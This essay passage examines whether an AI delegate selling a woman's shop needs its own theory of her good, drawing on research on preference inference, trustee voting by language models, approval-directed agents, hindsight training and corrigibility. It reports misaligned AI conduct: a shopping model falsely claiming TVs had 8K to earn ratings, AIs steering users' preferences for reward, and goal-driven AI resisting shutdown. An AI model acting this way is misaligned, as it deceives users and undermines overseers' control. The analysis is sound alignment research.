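*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved that an observer cannot infer what a person wants from her behaviour alone if she may be irrational. This holds even if the observer knows what she would do in every possible situation.

Suppose Nadia has often chosen between $100 now and $110 in a month, and has always taken the $100. Her delegate could explain this in several ways.

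| What Nadia wants | How she chooses | What the delegate should do |
|---|---|---|
| Money soon, even if it is less | She picks what she wants | Take offer A |
| As much money as possible | She mistakenly grabs whatever comes first | Take offer B |
| Nothing in particular | Out of habit | Take either |
| As little money as possible, especially soon | She always picks what she wants least | Give the shop away |

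The explanations in every row predict that Nadia will take the $100. Watching her for another year won't help the delegate choose between them, because the delegate can extend each one to fit whatever she does next.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person's wishes with a reward function R, which gives each action a score. A planner p, which contains the person's rationality and biases, turns R into behaviour π. An explanation fits if p(R) = π. Some planner fits any given reward function, since a planner can produce π whatever R is. If p and R fit, so do their opposites. The planner −p treats every reward function as p would treat its negative, so (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. This is how the last row of the table follows from the top one. An observer that can't rule out any reward function also can't act safely, because whatever it does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under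 some reward function compatible with everything it has seen.

Most people would dismiss the idea that Nadia wants to be poor as absurdly contrived, and would look for the simplest explanation instead. The title of the paper refers to this response, and the paper shows that it fails. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function. Reversing both takes only a few extra characters, so wanting to be poor and always choosing badly is about as simple as wanting money and choosing well. The explanation from habit is close to the simplest possible, because it contains little beyond a description of what Nadia does. A realistic account of her has to include the strength of each of her biases, so it is probably longer than the absurd ones. (They argue for this last point but do not prove it.)

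Their solution is to add "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake, which observation cannot supply. A common one is that people choose roughly well but make random errors, so they are exponentially more likely to choose better options. This rules out the possibility that Nadia always picks what she wants least. But it also means that every steady habit counts as a real preference, so the delegate would conclude that she wants money soon and take offer A.

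A designer could instead assume that people sometimes overvalue whatever is immediate. The delegate might then ask Nadia to choose between $100 in 12 months and $110 in 13. If she waits for the $110, a one-month delay seems to bother her only when it starts today. Her choices show the inconsistency, but the designer has to assume that the impatient choice is the mistake.

Looking at how a person reaches her decisions might also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice holds a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and have calculated that the odds favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is better. These wishes are opposites, but both lead her to call. If Alice were a computer program, her code might show whether she was calculating the odds or reading Bob's behaviour, provided the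 names in it meant what they seemed to mean. Nobody can yet read Nadia's brain in this way.

People lack such access, yet they constantly judge what others want and when others are being foolish, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people must share many normative assumptions. But judgements about rationality vary between cultures, and people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions. A delegate therefore can't treat Nadia's latest opinion about which of her choices were mistakes as final.

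The result undermines the claim that Nadia's delegate could simply observe her values. But the assumptions the delegate needs are modest compared with what value alignment requires. A designer can assume that people don't usually want to be poor, and that a hasty choice they later regret was probably a mistake, without deciding whether restaurants matter more than savings. Nadia's friends make the same assumptions, and we don't think they need a theory of the human good to understand her. So step 5 is right that the delegate must bring some assumptions about values, but wrong to treat them as equivalent to a complete set of good goals.

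### When a model judges what is good for people

A language model probably absorbs many of these assumptions from human writing, but it may also absorb opinions unrelated to the person it serves. The experiment by Fulay and colleagues, in which models voted on behalf of 100 invented Americans, is the best available test of how a model decides when it hasn't been told everything about what a person wants.

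The study takes its idea of a trustee from the politician Edmund Burke, who told the electors of Bristol in 1774 that "your representative owes you, not his industry only, but his judgment". Burke thought a representative who gave up that judgement to please them would be betraying them. Fulay and colleagues had GPT-4o write the voters' biographies. They chose ten contested policies and five on which experts largely agree, and wrote each in two opposite versions. As a mirroring representative, a model answered questions such as "How would this person vote on the given issue?" As a trustee, the model scored from 0 to 100 how good the voter's outcome would be if the policy passed and if it failed.

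In the simpler of the two trustee methods, the model gave a short-term and a long-term score for each outcome. The researchers combined them as

U = w × short-term score + (1 − w) × long-term score,

where w is the weight on the short term, and the trustee voted for whichever outcome had the higher U. The other method used scores for six five-year periods and multiplied each period's score by α^t, where t runs from 0 to 5. An α close to 1 counts the distant future almost as much as the present.

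One of the invented voters, Maria, is a Republican manager who looks after her elderly parents. A Claude model scored universal healthcare at 55 for her in the short term and 70 in the long term. Without it, the scores were 75 and 50. The trustee therefore votes for universal healthcare if the long term gets more than half the weight, and against it if it gets less. The researchers tried the whole range of weights, but a working delegate would have to choose one, and so decide which outcome is better for Maria.

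When most of the weight was on the long term, all four models drifted towards their own default positions on contested policies. The researchers had identified these positions by asking each model whether each policy would benefit society.

| Model | Agreement with its own default as a mirroring representative | As a trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
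| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

Support rose for both immigration and limits on carbon emissions. Experts agree on the emissions limits, and support for them rose from 75% to nearly 100%. On the contested policies, Republicans' votes changed most. They matched the model's default 19% of the time when the model predicted their choices and 62% of the time when it judged their interests. The match rate for Democrats fell slightly, from 92% to 86%. It rose from 54% to 76% among voters earning under $50,000 and from 73% to 78% among those earning over $100,000.

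Some of this movement could be good judgement. Several of the contested policies, such as a state pension for everyone over 65, would benefit poorer people more, so a competent trustee might well vote for them on poorer voters' behalf. The models also sometimes departed from their defaults. Claude Haiku opposed considering race and gender in hiring and admissions by default, but as a trustee it supported the policy for 74% of voters, up from 43% when it predicted their own votes.

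Other results are harder to defend. GPT-4o mini decided that more immigration would be good for nearly all of the 100 voters, whatever their work or circumstances. It also voted to raise tariffs on behalf of 97% of them and to keep tariffs low on behalf of all of them, which suggests that it tended to vote yes regardless of the proposal.

The scores also depend on what the model counts as a benefit. GPT-4o predicted that Margaret, a Republican in poor health, would vote against the state pension because she believes in self-reliance. As a trustee, it scored the pension 85 in the short term and 90 in the long term, compared with 50 and 40 without it, so it would vote for the pension however the short and long term were weighted. It cited her income and medical costs but not her belief in self-reliance. On a conative theory, it should have taken that belief into account.

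Because the voters were invented, nobody can check even the predicted votes against real people. The experiment also covered only American politics. The models date from about 2024, and newer ones may do better, although each company's larger model moved further towards its default than the smaller one did.

The human surrogates in the NBER survey were also biased towards their own preferences. But those biases vary from one surrogate to another, whereas millions of delegates built on one model would share the same bias. Fulay and colleagues warn that this could concentrate decision-making power in a few companies.

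### Judging her good and leaving the choice to her

A delegate can form a view of Nadia's interests without being paternalistic. Paternalism means overriding or steering a person's choice for her own good. The delegate can tell Nadia why it thinks B is better and still sell to A if she insists. Hiding offer A from her or stalling until it expires would be paternalistic, because the delegate would be making the decision for her.

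A machine that only tried to satisfy Nadia's preferences would have a reason to take control away from her. Armstrong and Mindermann show that when a person is not fully rational, a machine can satisfy her preferences better by doing this. They note that their mathematics cannot yet represent self-determination, so under it, even failing to make someone perfectly rational counts as overriding her wishes. A delegate that leaves Nadia's decisions to her therefore needs some reason besides its estimate of what she wants.

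Anderson and colleagues accept that an AI should sometimes judge what is good for its user, but they propose limits on how it acts on that judgement. In the mode they recommend, users choose the AI's role. A concierge does what they ask, a collaborator thinks the problem through with them, and a coach challenges them. As a concierge, Nadia's delegate would sell to A. As a coach, it might ask whether she would lend $200,000 to a restaurant her brother didn't own. It would have to give a brief reason for any challenge, based on the evidence or her stated goals. She could overrule it, change the goal or switch it to another role.

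These limits answer much of the worry about paternalism, though Anderson and colleagues concede that default settings, labels and the wording of choices can still steer people. They want auditors to check for this and companies to disclose the aim of each mode.

Somebody still has to decide what the coach should aim at. Anderson and colleagues define well-being broadly, as a person's longer-term functioning and life outcomes, without committing to a philosophical theory. A painful training session can therefore count as good for an athlete. They suggest several signals for training such a coach. The cheapest scores single replies for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping the user live with uncertainty. The most expensive compares whole conversations by how much users later regretted the outcome. For evaluation, they also mention standard questionnaires, including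 one on life satisfaction.

These measures can give different results for Nadia. Ten years after the restaurant fails, she has no regrets, but she is poorer and may be less satisfied with her life than she would have been with B's monthly payments. A coach trained to reduce regret might encourage her to back her brother, while one trained to raise life satisfaction might warn her against it. She can overrule advice she rejects, but that power protects her less if she is persuaded by advice based on a measure she would not have chosen.

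Laukkonen and colleagues, whose affiliations include Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, emphasise who has the authority to choose such aims. They distinguish consented guidance, in which users authorise an AI to help them act in line with their own higher goals, from technocratic imposition, in which somebody else defines or enforces those goals. They compare consented guidance to hiring a lawyer or doctor for their better judgement while remaining free to refuse their advice. People who prefer an AI that just follows instructions should be able to have one.

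By this standard, Nadia may let her delegate judge what is good for her, so long as she has asked it to and can stop. These conditions make the delegate's judgement legitimate but not necessarily accurate, and the charge of paternalism is mostly about legitimacy. But a client can ask about a lawyer's reputation and choose another with different views, whereas Laukkonen and colleagues point out that a small number of institutions build the models everyone else relies on. They warn against training data that reflects only the typical opinions of AI researchers in San Francisco, and they would spread oversight among many bodies and let communities adapt the models to their own values. Without such measures, Nadia could choose a coach freely and still get the same opinions about family, risk and old age as everyone else who uses the model.

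## Can the principal's own considered judgement stand in?

Step 4 of the argument assumes that a delegate serving Nadia's interests needs its own view of them. Perhaps it could follow her considered preference instead, so that any theory of the good involved would be hers. But she hasn't considered the matter yet, so the delegate has to find out what she would conclude. Researchers have suggested using her present opinion of a plan, her opinion after she has seen the results, or the opinion she would reach after long reflection.

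### What she would say of the plan now

A delegate that maximises Nadia's eventual rating has a reason to change Nadia, for instance with the story of the ruined seller. Christiano proposed a different procedure, described in Arbital's *Approval directed agents*. An AI called Arthur estimates how its overseer, Hugh, would rate each possible action "if he considered it at length", and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Nadia's delegate would estimate how Nadia, as she is this morning, would rate a plan to make her dread B. She would hate it, so the delegate would drop the plan even though it would have worked, and nobody would have to decide which offer is better.

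Abram Demski (2018), in *Stable Pointers to Value II*, compares approval-directed agents to an older method for keeping machines from tampering with their own scores. A machine built to get a high output from its scoring program may rewrite the program. If it judges its plans with its current program, rewriting usually scores badly, because the current program assigns no value to it. Approval-directed agents use the same method, but a person judges the plans instead of a program.

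People sometimes work this way, according to Steven Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*. Alex admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex could trick Hugh into thinking him honest, and Hugh would be impressed when the trick came off. But the Hugh whom Alex imagines while making the plan is appalled, so the plan feels bad and Alex usually drops it. Byrnes takes this as evidence that a capable mind can have such a motive, and offers no method for giving one to an AI. (The "IDA" of the title is iterated distillation and amplification, Christiano's family of methods for building approval-directed agents, which Byrnes thinks would not work very well.)

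Byrnes restates two difficulties that Demski had raised. Nadia can't inspect every plan her delegate considers. A person going about his day considers several plans a second, and Byrnes thinks that useful work by advanced AI would require billions or trillions of evaluations. The delegate therefore has to consult a learned stand-in for Nadia, and the stand-in can be wrong. When a commenter asked what would correct imagined approval once it drifted from what is actually good, Byrnes replied that his post contained no plan for alignment.

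Demski's paper shows one way such a stand-in could go wrong. It describes an AI that learns what counts as building a bridge from labelled examples. The concept "whatever people labelled as a bridge in these examples" fits the examples at least as well as "a bridge" does. Similarly, a delegate that learns from Nadia's past ratings may learn what makes her tap 9 on her phone. It was supposed to learn what she would say after considering a plan at length, but her phone holds only quick ratings, and more of those won't help it tell the two apart.

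The other difficulty is that the stand-in is limited by Nadia's own understanding. Suppose the delegate thinks of taking B and selling the first eight years of payments to an investor. At 5% interest, that would raise about $118,000 for the restaurant and still leave her an income for the last twelve years. If Nadia has never heard of such an arrangement, an accurate model of her may rate it poorly. Byrnes's example is an AI inventing nanotechnology, with plans the supervisor cannot understand. In Arbital's chess example, Arthur plays the moves that Hugh thinks are good, which are not always good.

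Christiano would improve the imagined overseer. Hugh only rates actions hypothetically, so he can have days to think, powerful computers and a staff of assistants. Arbital's *Act based agents* adds that users need only be close to their AI in ability, so it would be fine for a person to take a few days to evaluate a decision the AI made in seconds. This would probably solve the problem with the plan to sell eight years of payments, since an accountant could explain it in an afternoon. But somebody has to choose what the imaginary accountant tells her, and a plan described as "cash for your brother" may get a better rating than the same plan described as "eight years without income".

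Even Nadia's rating scale affects the outcome. In another of Christiano's examples, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, Arthur drives across, because crossing is probably the best action. Hugh should instead rate driving onto a bridge that collapses as terrible and excessive caution as only mildly bad. Similarly, Nadia's delegate can weigh the chance of a default properly only if her ratings show how bad a default would be for her, which is a judgement about her good that she makes herself.

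When Nadia understands a choice, then, a delegate that relies on her present approval can predict her opinion and mostly doesn't have to judge what is good for her. Christiano also argues that mistakes will tend to be mild, since an AI needs only the vaguest understanding of people to guess that they wouldn't approve of being killed. This is reassuring about disasters, but it helps less in choosing between A and B, where a slightly inaccurate model of Nadia could easily reverse their ranking.

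### What she would say once she had seen the results

Nadia's opinion of a sale this morning depends on what she expects to follow from it, and her delegate can influence her expectations. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, attribute much of the harm done by training on immediate ratings to this kind of influence. A person who rates a conversation is partly rating their own forecast of what it will lead to, so a model can earn a better rating by making that forecast more optimistic. They propose showing raters the consequences before they rate. Waiting for real consequences would be slow, and exposing people to bad ones would be unethical, so a language model simulates what the person would decide and what would happen next.

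The remedy works because the chatbot's claims do not affect the simulated outcome. Developers can keep the conversation out of the simulator's prompt, so that praising a television does not improve its simulated picture quality. The simulator may still be inaccurate, but the chatbot gains nothing by encouraging its errors.

Liang and colleagues tested the idea on small Llama models that acted as shopping assistants. A larger model simulated the customers and the outcomes, and each task supplied 10,000 comparisons for training. A customer might need a television with 8K resolution, but only the assistant could see the specifications. A purchase that failed the requirement scored −1. One that met it scored the lowest price of a suitable item divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when a suitable item was available for $400 scored 0.8. Buying nothing scored 0.

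As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose but this score fell below zero. One model trained this way told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The model trained with simulated hindsight correctly said that none of them had it.

The researchers then recruited 200 people and assigned half of them to each kind of model.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
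|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after buyers learned whether the item met the requirement | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on choices to return the item | 64% | 23% |

The two models are equally good if judged by the table's first row alone. The other rows are strong evidence that hindsight can expose when a model has won approval with false reports, at least in a simple shop with prewritten replies and ten scenarios. Training on shopping also improved one model's average score on tests of hallucination, or made-up content, from 0.44 to 0.50, but barely changed its sycophancy.

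But the experimenters told participants what they needed, so hindsight only had to reveal whether the television was 8K, not whether the customer was right to want 8K. Nadia asked only for "the best deal", so someone would have to decide which consequences to simulate and how far ahead. Suppose the simulator shows her bank balance, assuming that she invests everything she receives at 5%. The $200,000 from A is worth more than B's payments to date for a little over 16 years, so A looks like the better sale after ten years and B after twenty. Including the restaurant and her brother's gratitude would change the picture again.

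The method also does not protect Nadia's preferences from the delegate's influence. In Liang and colleagues' mathematics, the user's preferences stay fixed while her beliefs change, and raters see the simulated outcome after the conversation. If the delegate had persuaded Nadia that depending on a buyer is humiliating, she would look at twenty simulated years of punctual payments and still be glad she chose A.

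So with hindsight, the delegate has very little to judge when the principal has said what would count as success. When she hasn't, whoever designs the simulation does much of the judging. Liang and colleagues note that a simple query may not capture long, many-stage processes, and the next twenty years of someone's life are a process of that kind.

### What she would want on reflection

Christiano has described the target for an AI assistant as a person's "short-term preferences-on-reflection". "Short-term" means that the preferences are about the near future, such as keeping control, staying informed or holding on to money. "On reflection" means that they are the preferences she would have if she thought for much longer than she ever will. They needn't be short-sighted, because she can rank the next steps by where they lead. In chess, the equivalent is the next move a player would choose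 after an enormous search. Nadia's might be to see the buyer's accounts before deciding, which is much easier to predict than her mature opinion on how to live.

More reflection isn't always better. Christiano worries in Arbital's *Approval directed agents* that very long thought could change a person's priorities, perhaps by making them care less about the real world or convincing them that they live in a simulation. The suggested compromise is to use what the person would say after a few hours at their desk under normal conditions. That seems sensible, but it still involves choosing how much thinking should count.

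Philosophers have a more ambitious version of this idea in ideal-adviser theories, which hold that what is good for you is what a fully informed and perfectly rational version of you would advise. Metapsychology's review of *Facts, Values, and Norms*, a collection of essays by the philosopher Peter Railton, quotes his thought experiment. A person, A, gains complete knowledge of himself and unlimited powers of thought and imagination, becoming A+. A+ is then asked what "he would want his nonidealized self A to want". He advises A instead of choosing for himself because the two may need different things. A fully informed Nadia would have no use for a credit check on the buyer, because she would already know the result, but she would want the actual Nadia to get one.

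If Railton is right, a delegate that could predict this adviser perfectly could identify Nadia's interests without any opinions of its own about the good life. Its designers would still have taken a side by rejecting objective list theories, according to which even a perfectly informed person may want the wrong things.

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the approach "unworkable". crazy88 and a co-author, writing on LessWrong, summarise the objections. Nadia's outlook will change over the years, and so will that of her fully informed counterpart, so she will have many advisers who may disagree. Some lives may also be impossible to judge without living them, and living one may distort a person's judgement of another. The adviser would have to live each life, forget it, live the next and then remember them all. Remembering twenty years as the buyer's creditor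 may be quite unlike living them, and the process might drive her insane. Finally, an adviser used to perfection might see the real Nadia as we would see ourselves after a terrible brain injury, and conclude that she would be better off dead.

Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that a person may have no reason to care what her ideal adviser wants. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's paper, explains that the adviser needs emotional capacities that the person may lack. To judge how the sale would affect Nadia's co-owner, for instance, her adviser must be able to feel his anxiety about getting a stranger as a partner. If Nadia feels no such anxiety, the advice may move her no more than knowing that she would order chocolate pie if she loved chocolate. Rosati also doubts that the idea of such an adviser is coherent, because someone who could fully appreciate both a sympathetic life and an insensitive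 one might have no character left on which to base a preference.

Norlin replies that Rosati has not shown such an adviser to be impossible. The arguments also apply only to full information, so a theory based on what Nadia would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing might survive them. crazy88 and the co-author add that a definition of someone's good has to give the right answer in every case, whereas an AI trying to learn what that person values needs only a reasonably accurate estimate. So Nadia's delegate could find three people who once sold a business for monthly payments and let her ask them what it was like, rather than have her live through several lifetimes.

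The crowd of advisers is a problem for an estimate too. crazy88 and the co-author propose a parliament, an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which simulated versions of Nadia from different ages and possible lives vote and trade votes. This produces an answer, but somebody has to appoint the members. They point out that if most of her possible lives would drive her mad, filling the seats at random could give most of them to mad versions of her.

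Predicting Nadia's reflective preferences in principle removes all of the delegate's own judgement of her good, but in practice it removes less of it than the other two methods do, because nobody can check the prediction against a real answer. The delegate can ask Nadia whether it has guessed her present opinion correctly, but she can't tell it what she would conclude after a thousand years of thought. It can therefore supply its own conclusions without anybody noticing, and the trustee votes in Fulay and colleagues' experiment suggest that a language model might well do so.

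### Which Nadia counts?

Whichever method the delegate uses, someone must decide what Nadia learns, how long she thinks about it and at what age her opinion counts. *On the limits of idealized values* lists several ways to improve a person's judgement, including giving them all the relevant information, acquainting them vividly with the facts, and removing their biases. These can lead to different answers. A spreadsheet and a vivid picture of waiting for the buyer's payment every month would both leave Nadia better informed, but the spreadsheet may persuade her to take B and the picture may persuade her to take A.

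*Well-Being, Autonomy, and the Horizon Problem* explains why this is awkward for any theory that bases a person's good on her own attitudes. Such a theory has to separate her flawed attitudes from her sound ones, which is hard to do while leaving her the final authority. If the delegate discounts Nadia's dread of monthly payments as a bias, for example, it has overruled her about her own life.

A considered judgement can also become outdated, a problem Micah Carroll and colleagues analyse in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, a person can be in different cognitive states, covering her beliefs, emotions and preferences, and each state has its own way of scoring the AI's actions. Those actions can move her from one state to another. If no course of action scores best by the standards of every state she could reach, the model alone does not determine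 what the AI should do.

Suppose that Nadia is 40 when the offers come in, and that she would score the possible outcomes out of 10 as follows.

| | Nadia at 40 | Nadia at 60, if the delegate leaves her opinions alone | Nadia at 60, after 20 years of the delegate praising her choice of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell to A | 9 | 4 | 10 |
| Sell to B | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Keep her half of the shop | 7 | 5 | 5 |

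At 40 Nadia wants cash for her brother, and at 60 she would rather have had the income. If the delegate goes by her scores at 40, it sells to A. If it aims for the highest score at 60, it can get a 10 by selling to A and spending twenty years congratulating her, whereas selling to B would get an 8. Carroll and colleagues call this objective a carte blanche for influence, and they think ordinary training on human feedback resembles it.

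Letting her score each year as she lives it doesn't solve the problem. If her opinions drift steadily between 40 and 60, A averages 6.5 and B averages 7, but A with congratulations averages 9.5. The paper's starkest example is Bob, who does not want his AI to show him conspiracy theories. The AI loses 100 points if it shows him one, but doing so turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then awards 100 points for each new theory. If the AI plans more than two steps ahead, it scores higher by converting him.

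The delegate could count only the opinions Nadia would have reached without its influence. B then wins by 7 to 6.5, and the delegate gains nothing by congratulating her. But it also gets no credit for helping her reach wiser opinions than she would have reached alone. The most cautious rule lets the delegate act only if every person Nadia might become would like the result at least as much as if it had done nothing. Nadia at 60 would rather keep the shop than have A, and Nadia at 40 would rather keep it than have B, so the rule stops the delegate from selling the shop even though she hired it to do so.

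Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be useful. One of the eight treats a particular state as the correct one and uses its scores throughout. They put Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition under this objective, and ideal advisers belong there too. The designer has to make a value judgement to choose the correct state, because neither the mathematics nor the person's behaviour determines which state that is.

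Relying on Nadia's present opinion doesn't solve the problem either. The paper uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate being one. An AI that follows his present wishes will push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he becomes. Nadia might likewise approve today of an arrangement that she will resent for decades, and a delegate that considers only her present opinion has no reason to warn her.

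Demski's later essay *Legitimate Deliberation* suggests choosing among a person's judgements by how she reached them instead of when. An AI that treats every future opinion of its trainers as correct can make itself right by manipulating them, so Demski would have it discount any opinion that came from manipulation or tampering with the feedback. This would rule out the last column of Nadia's table, where her enthusiasm for A comes from twenty years of flattery. It would not settle the disagreement between the other two columns, because Nadia reached both opinions honestly.

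Demski suspects that legitimacy in this sense is as complex as human values, and lists dozens of features that good reasoning might have, from logical validity to surviving attempts to disprove it. A commenter on the essay adds that people hold conflicting ideas of legitimacy, which could lead them to different conclusions. If so, a delegate that follows Nadia's considered judgement still faces a smaller version of step 5, in which it needs standards for good thinking instead of a theory of the good life. Demski hopes that people and AI systems could start with rough standards and improve them together.

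For a single sale, the standards could be quite rough. Carroll and colleagues observe that people generally help each other in acceptable ways without any theory of changing selves. Nadia can also choose much of the procedure herself. She might tell the delegate to show her an accountant's figures, give her a month to think, and remind her of what people in their sixties tend to regret about money. The delegate would then have far less to decide, and she could check whether it had followed her instructions. But Nadia would be giving those instructions at 40, and the older woman who may need B's payments would have only as much say as her younger self allows.

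## Does a correctable delegate avoid the problem?

Nadia's delegate may misjudge what is good for her, however carefully it consults her. The mistake matters less if she finds out in time and can overrule the delegate, and a corrigible delegate helps her do both. Someone who gives this reply accepts step 4, that the delegate needs some view of Nadia's interests, but rejects step 5. An AI that nobody will correct needs very good goals from the start, but a crude idea of Nadia's good might be enough for a delegate she can correct.

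### A rough model of Nadia

Christiano set out the case in *Corrigibility* (2017). The post describes AI systems that would help users find out whether they had built the right AI, fix mistakes, avoid unpleasant surprises, clarify their preferences and keep control of their resources. Christiano thinks this needs no special mechanism if the AI acts on its user's short-term preferences. Nadia's include a preference that her delegate stop when she tells it to, so if it carried on selling the shop, it would have misjudged what she wants.

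The delegate may misjudge Nadia in other ways, so the argument depends on how little the delegate needs to know about her. It needs detailed knowledge of her to choose between A and B, but hardly any to predict that she would object to a forged valuation or to a sale she couldn't call off. Yudkowsky suspected that such predictions only look easy to humans. Christiano replied that it is easier to recognise that a plan will mislead someone than to invent the plan. A delegate clever enough to deceive Nadia should therefore be able to tell that she would mind, and a cleverer one should predict her reactions even better.

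The next claim is that a corrigible AI wants people to correct its errors. Suppose the delegate wrongly assumes that Nadia discounts future money at 8% a year. It then values B at about $179,000 and recommends A. If it cared only about getting her the deal it thinks is better, it would have a reason to hide the 8% from her, since she might change it. Even with a poor understanding of her, a corrigible delegate knows that she would want it to understand her better, so it shows her the figure. She changes it to 5%, the value of B rises to $227,000, and the delegate changes its recommendation.

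Christiano applies the same reasoning to AI systems that build other AI systems. Most agents would rather build successors that share their own preferences, so any distortion gets passed on. A corrigible agent would rather build successors that share its overseer's preferences, so each generation should match those preferences better than the last. Many imperfect starting points would then lead to acceptable results, and Christiano calls this a "broad basin of attraction".

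The argument also counts against giving a delegate strong views about Nadia's good. A delegate might share her long-term values almost exactly and accept correction only because correction usually serves them. Once it is sure that she will need B's income at 60, her order to sell to A becomes an obstacle. Christiano warns that with this kind of corrigibility, even a slight difference in values can make an AI and its overseer adversaries.

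Christiano calls the account simplified and informal, and accepts that some small flaws would still push an AI out of the basin. A learned model of what people object to can also fail in unfamiliar situations. Christiano hopes to address this mainly through adversarial training, in which developers search for situations that make the model fail and train it on them.

The basin works through repeated correction, but Nadia will sell her half of the shop only once. The delegates in Project Deal closed their sales without checking back, which was fine for second-hand goods at about $12. For the shop, she has to see the 8% discount rate before the delegate signs anything, and she has to recognise it as a mistake. If she doesn't know what a discount rate is, 8% will look as reasonable to her as 5%.

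Correctability may also make the delegate a weaker negotiator. A commenter on Christiano's post points out that if people can override any promise their AI makes, other AI systems can't trust that AI more than they trust its owner. So a buyer who wants a firm answer by Friday will want it from Nadia herself. One answer in the same discussion is for Nadia to make the binding commitment and the delegate to carry it out.

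### Making correction the only goal

Christiano's delegate is corrigible only as far as Nadia wants it to be. If she is impatient and would rather not hear about discount rates, it may stop mentioning them. Max Harms, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, does not expect enough corrigibility to emerge from an AI with another goal. *0. CAST* (2024), which opens Harms's series on "corrigibility as singular target", argues for making corrigibility the AI's only goal, rather than full alignment or satisfying people's local preferences.

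Harms argues, according to Wilbin's summary of an interview, that any goal other than corrigibility works against it. An AI that wants to cure cancer will cure more of it if nobody switches it off, so it has a reason to resist shutdown even if its developers also trained it to accept correction. Harms's AI would therefore want only to keep its principal in charge, and would work on cancer because the principal asked it to. Harms also hopes that a nearly corrigible AI would help people make it fully corrigible.

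*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) illustrates the idea with small cases. When told to maximise a company's profits, the AI first asks over what period, by what methods, and whether it should flag harm to others. If it finds the fridge open, it shuts the door and says so, because its principal can warm the food later but could not undo the spoiling. If the principal tells it to throw out everything in the pantry, it should not give the unexpired tins to a food bank, because it would then be pursuing some good of its own. The paper proposes experiments and reports no results.

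In Nadia's sale, the two kinds of delegate would probably behave as follows.

| Situation | Christiano's delegate | Harms's delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia says "get me the best deal" | Estimates which offer she would prefer, and shows her the estimate because she would want to see it | Asks what she means by "best", and makes sure she can halt the sale |
| She orders a sale to A, and B looks better | Tells her so, then sells to A because she wants her orders followed | Checks that she understands the cost, then sells to A |
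| A expires tonight and she can't be reached | Accepts A if it is confident that she would want it to | Asks the buyer for more time |

In the first row, Christiano's delegate needs a view of what Nadia wants, while Harms's delegate can ask her questions instead. In the second, both leave the decision to her. The last row is harder for Harms's delegate because, if the buyer refuses to wait, the delegate must either accept A or let it lapse, and Nadia can't reverse either choice. The fridge case looks easier because nearly everyone wants unspoiled food. In the sale, the delegate can't tell which loss would be worse without some idea of what Nadia wants the money for.

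Harms also tried to put the goal into mathematics. The formula took a set of values and compared two cases, one in which a person's orders express those values and one in which they express some other set. The AI's score was how much better the first case turned out than the second, judged by the first set of values. This was meant to reward the AI for responding to orders. In November 2025 Harms reported that the formula would reward making the world as bad as possible whenever orders match what the person actually wants, as they usually do. That is the second case, and because the formula subtracts its value, a powerful AI could raise its score by making that case worse.

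Harms discarded the formula but still thinks corrigibility is the right target. The formula also relied on judgements about value, because someone had to decide which possible human values to include and how likely each was.

### What counts as control

Both proposals assume that an AI can tell when a person has resources and is in control. Wei Dai, who writes about alignment, doubts that it can do this without knowing what the person values. Dai thinks that people may not recognise a resource that is valuable for their long-term goals, and that they may listen to an argument, change their minds and lose control without noticing.

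Nadia, for example, has known her regular customers for 20 years. Their goodwill may be the most useful thing she owns if she wants to open another business, but it is worth very little to her if she is finished with shops. A delegate told to protect her resources has to decide whether to give up part of the price so that she can contact those customers later. Control is no easier to identify. After a few months of good advice, Nadia may approve everything the delegate suggests. She can still stop it, but she no longer thinks to, and an observer could call this either well-earned trust or a loss of control.

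The delegate could try to predict what Nadia would want on reflection, but she can't check such a prediction, so it is better to ask her. The delegate can find out whether the customers are important to her by asking one question, and it needs only to suspect that they might be in order to ask.

Asking Nadia works less well in a fast market. Dai points out that other people's AI systems may use a superhuman understanding of which steps serve their users' long-term goals. A delegate limited to Nadia's understanding could lose to them, while one that acts on a better understanding must make more decisions that she can't assess. In *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022), Dai asks whether human values have their own basin of attraction. The answer matters because the basin Christiano describes draws the delegate towards Nadia's preferences. If those preferences are mistaken,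 she needs some other way to improve them.

Stuart Armstrong, who proved with Mindermann that behaviour alone can't reveal an irrational person's wishes, finds a similar limit here. *The limits of corrigibility* (2018) claims that beyond a few simple examples, a strongly corrigible AI has to work out human values, and that this matters more as its decisions become more powerful and long-term. Armstrong imagines an AI butler whose actions will determine what its employer comes to value, whatever it does. Suppose Nadia has sold the shop and asks her delegate to plan her next year. It could fill her weeks with visits to empty restaurants, fill them with evening classes, or leave them empty, and each choice would change what she wants by December in a different way.

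Yudkowsky answered that an AI in this position may have no corrigible action available, and should say so. Armstrong accepts that this meets the objection, but finds it hard to see how a powerful AI could then do anything, since nearly everything it did would influence people. The answer is more workable for Nadia's delegate, which can tell her that any plan will push her in some direction, offer her three plans, and let her pick one. Choosing which three to offer still influences her, but much less than choosing her year for her would. When selling the shop, the delegate influences her values even less, provided it sticks to the figures.

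### Whether corrigibility has a simple core

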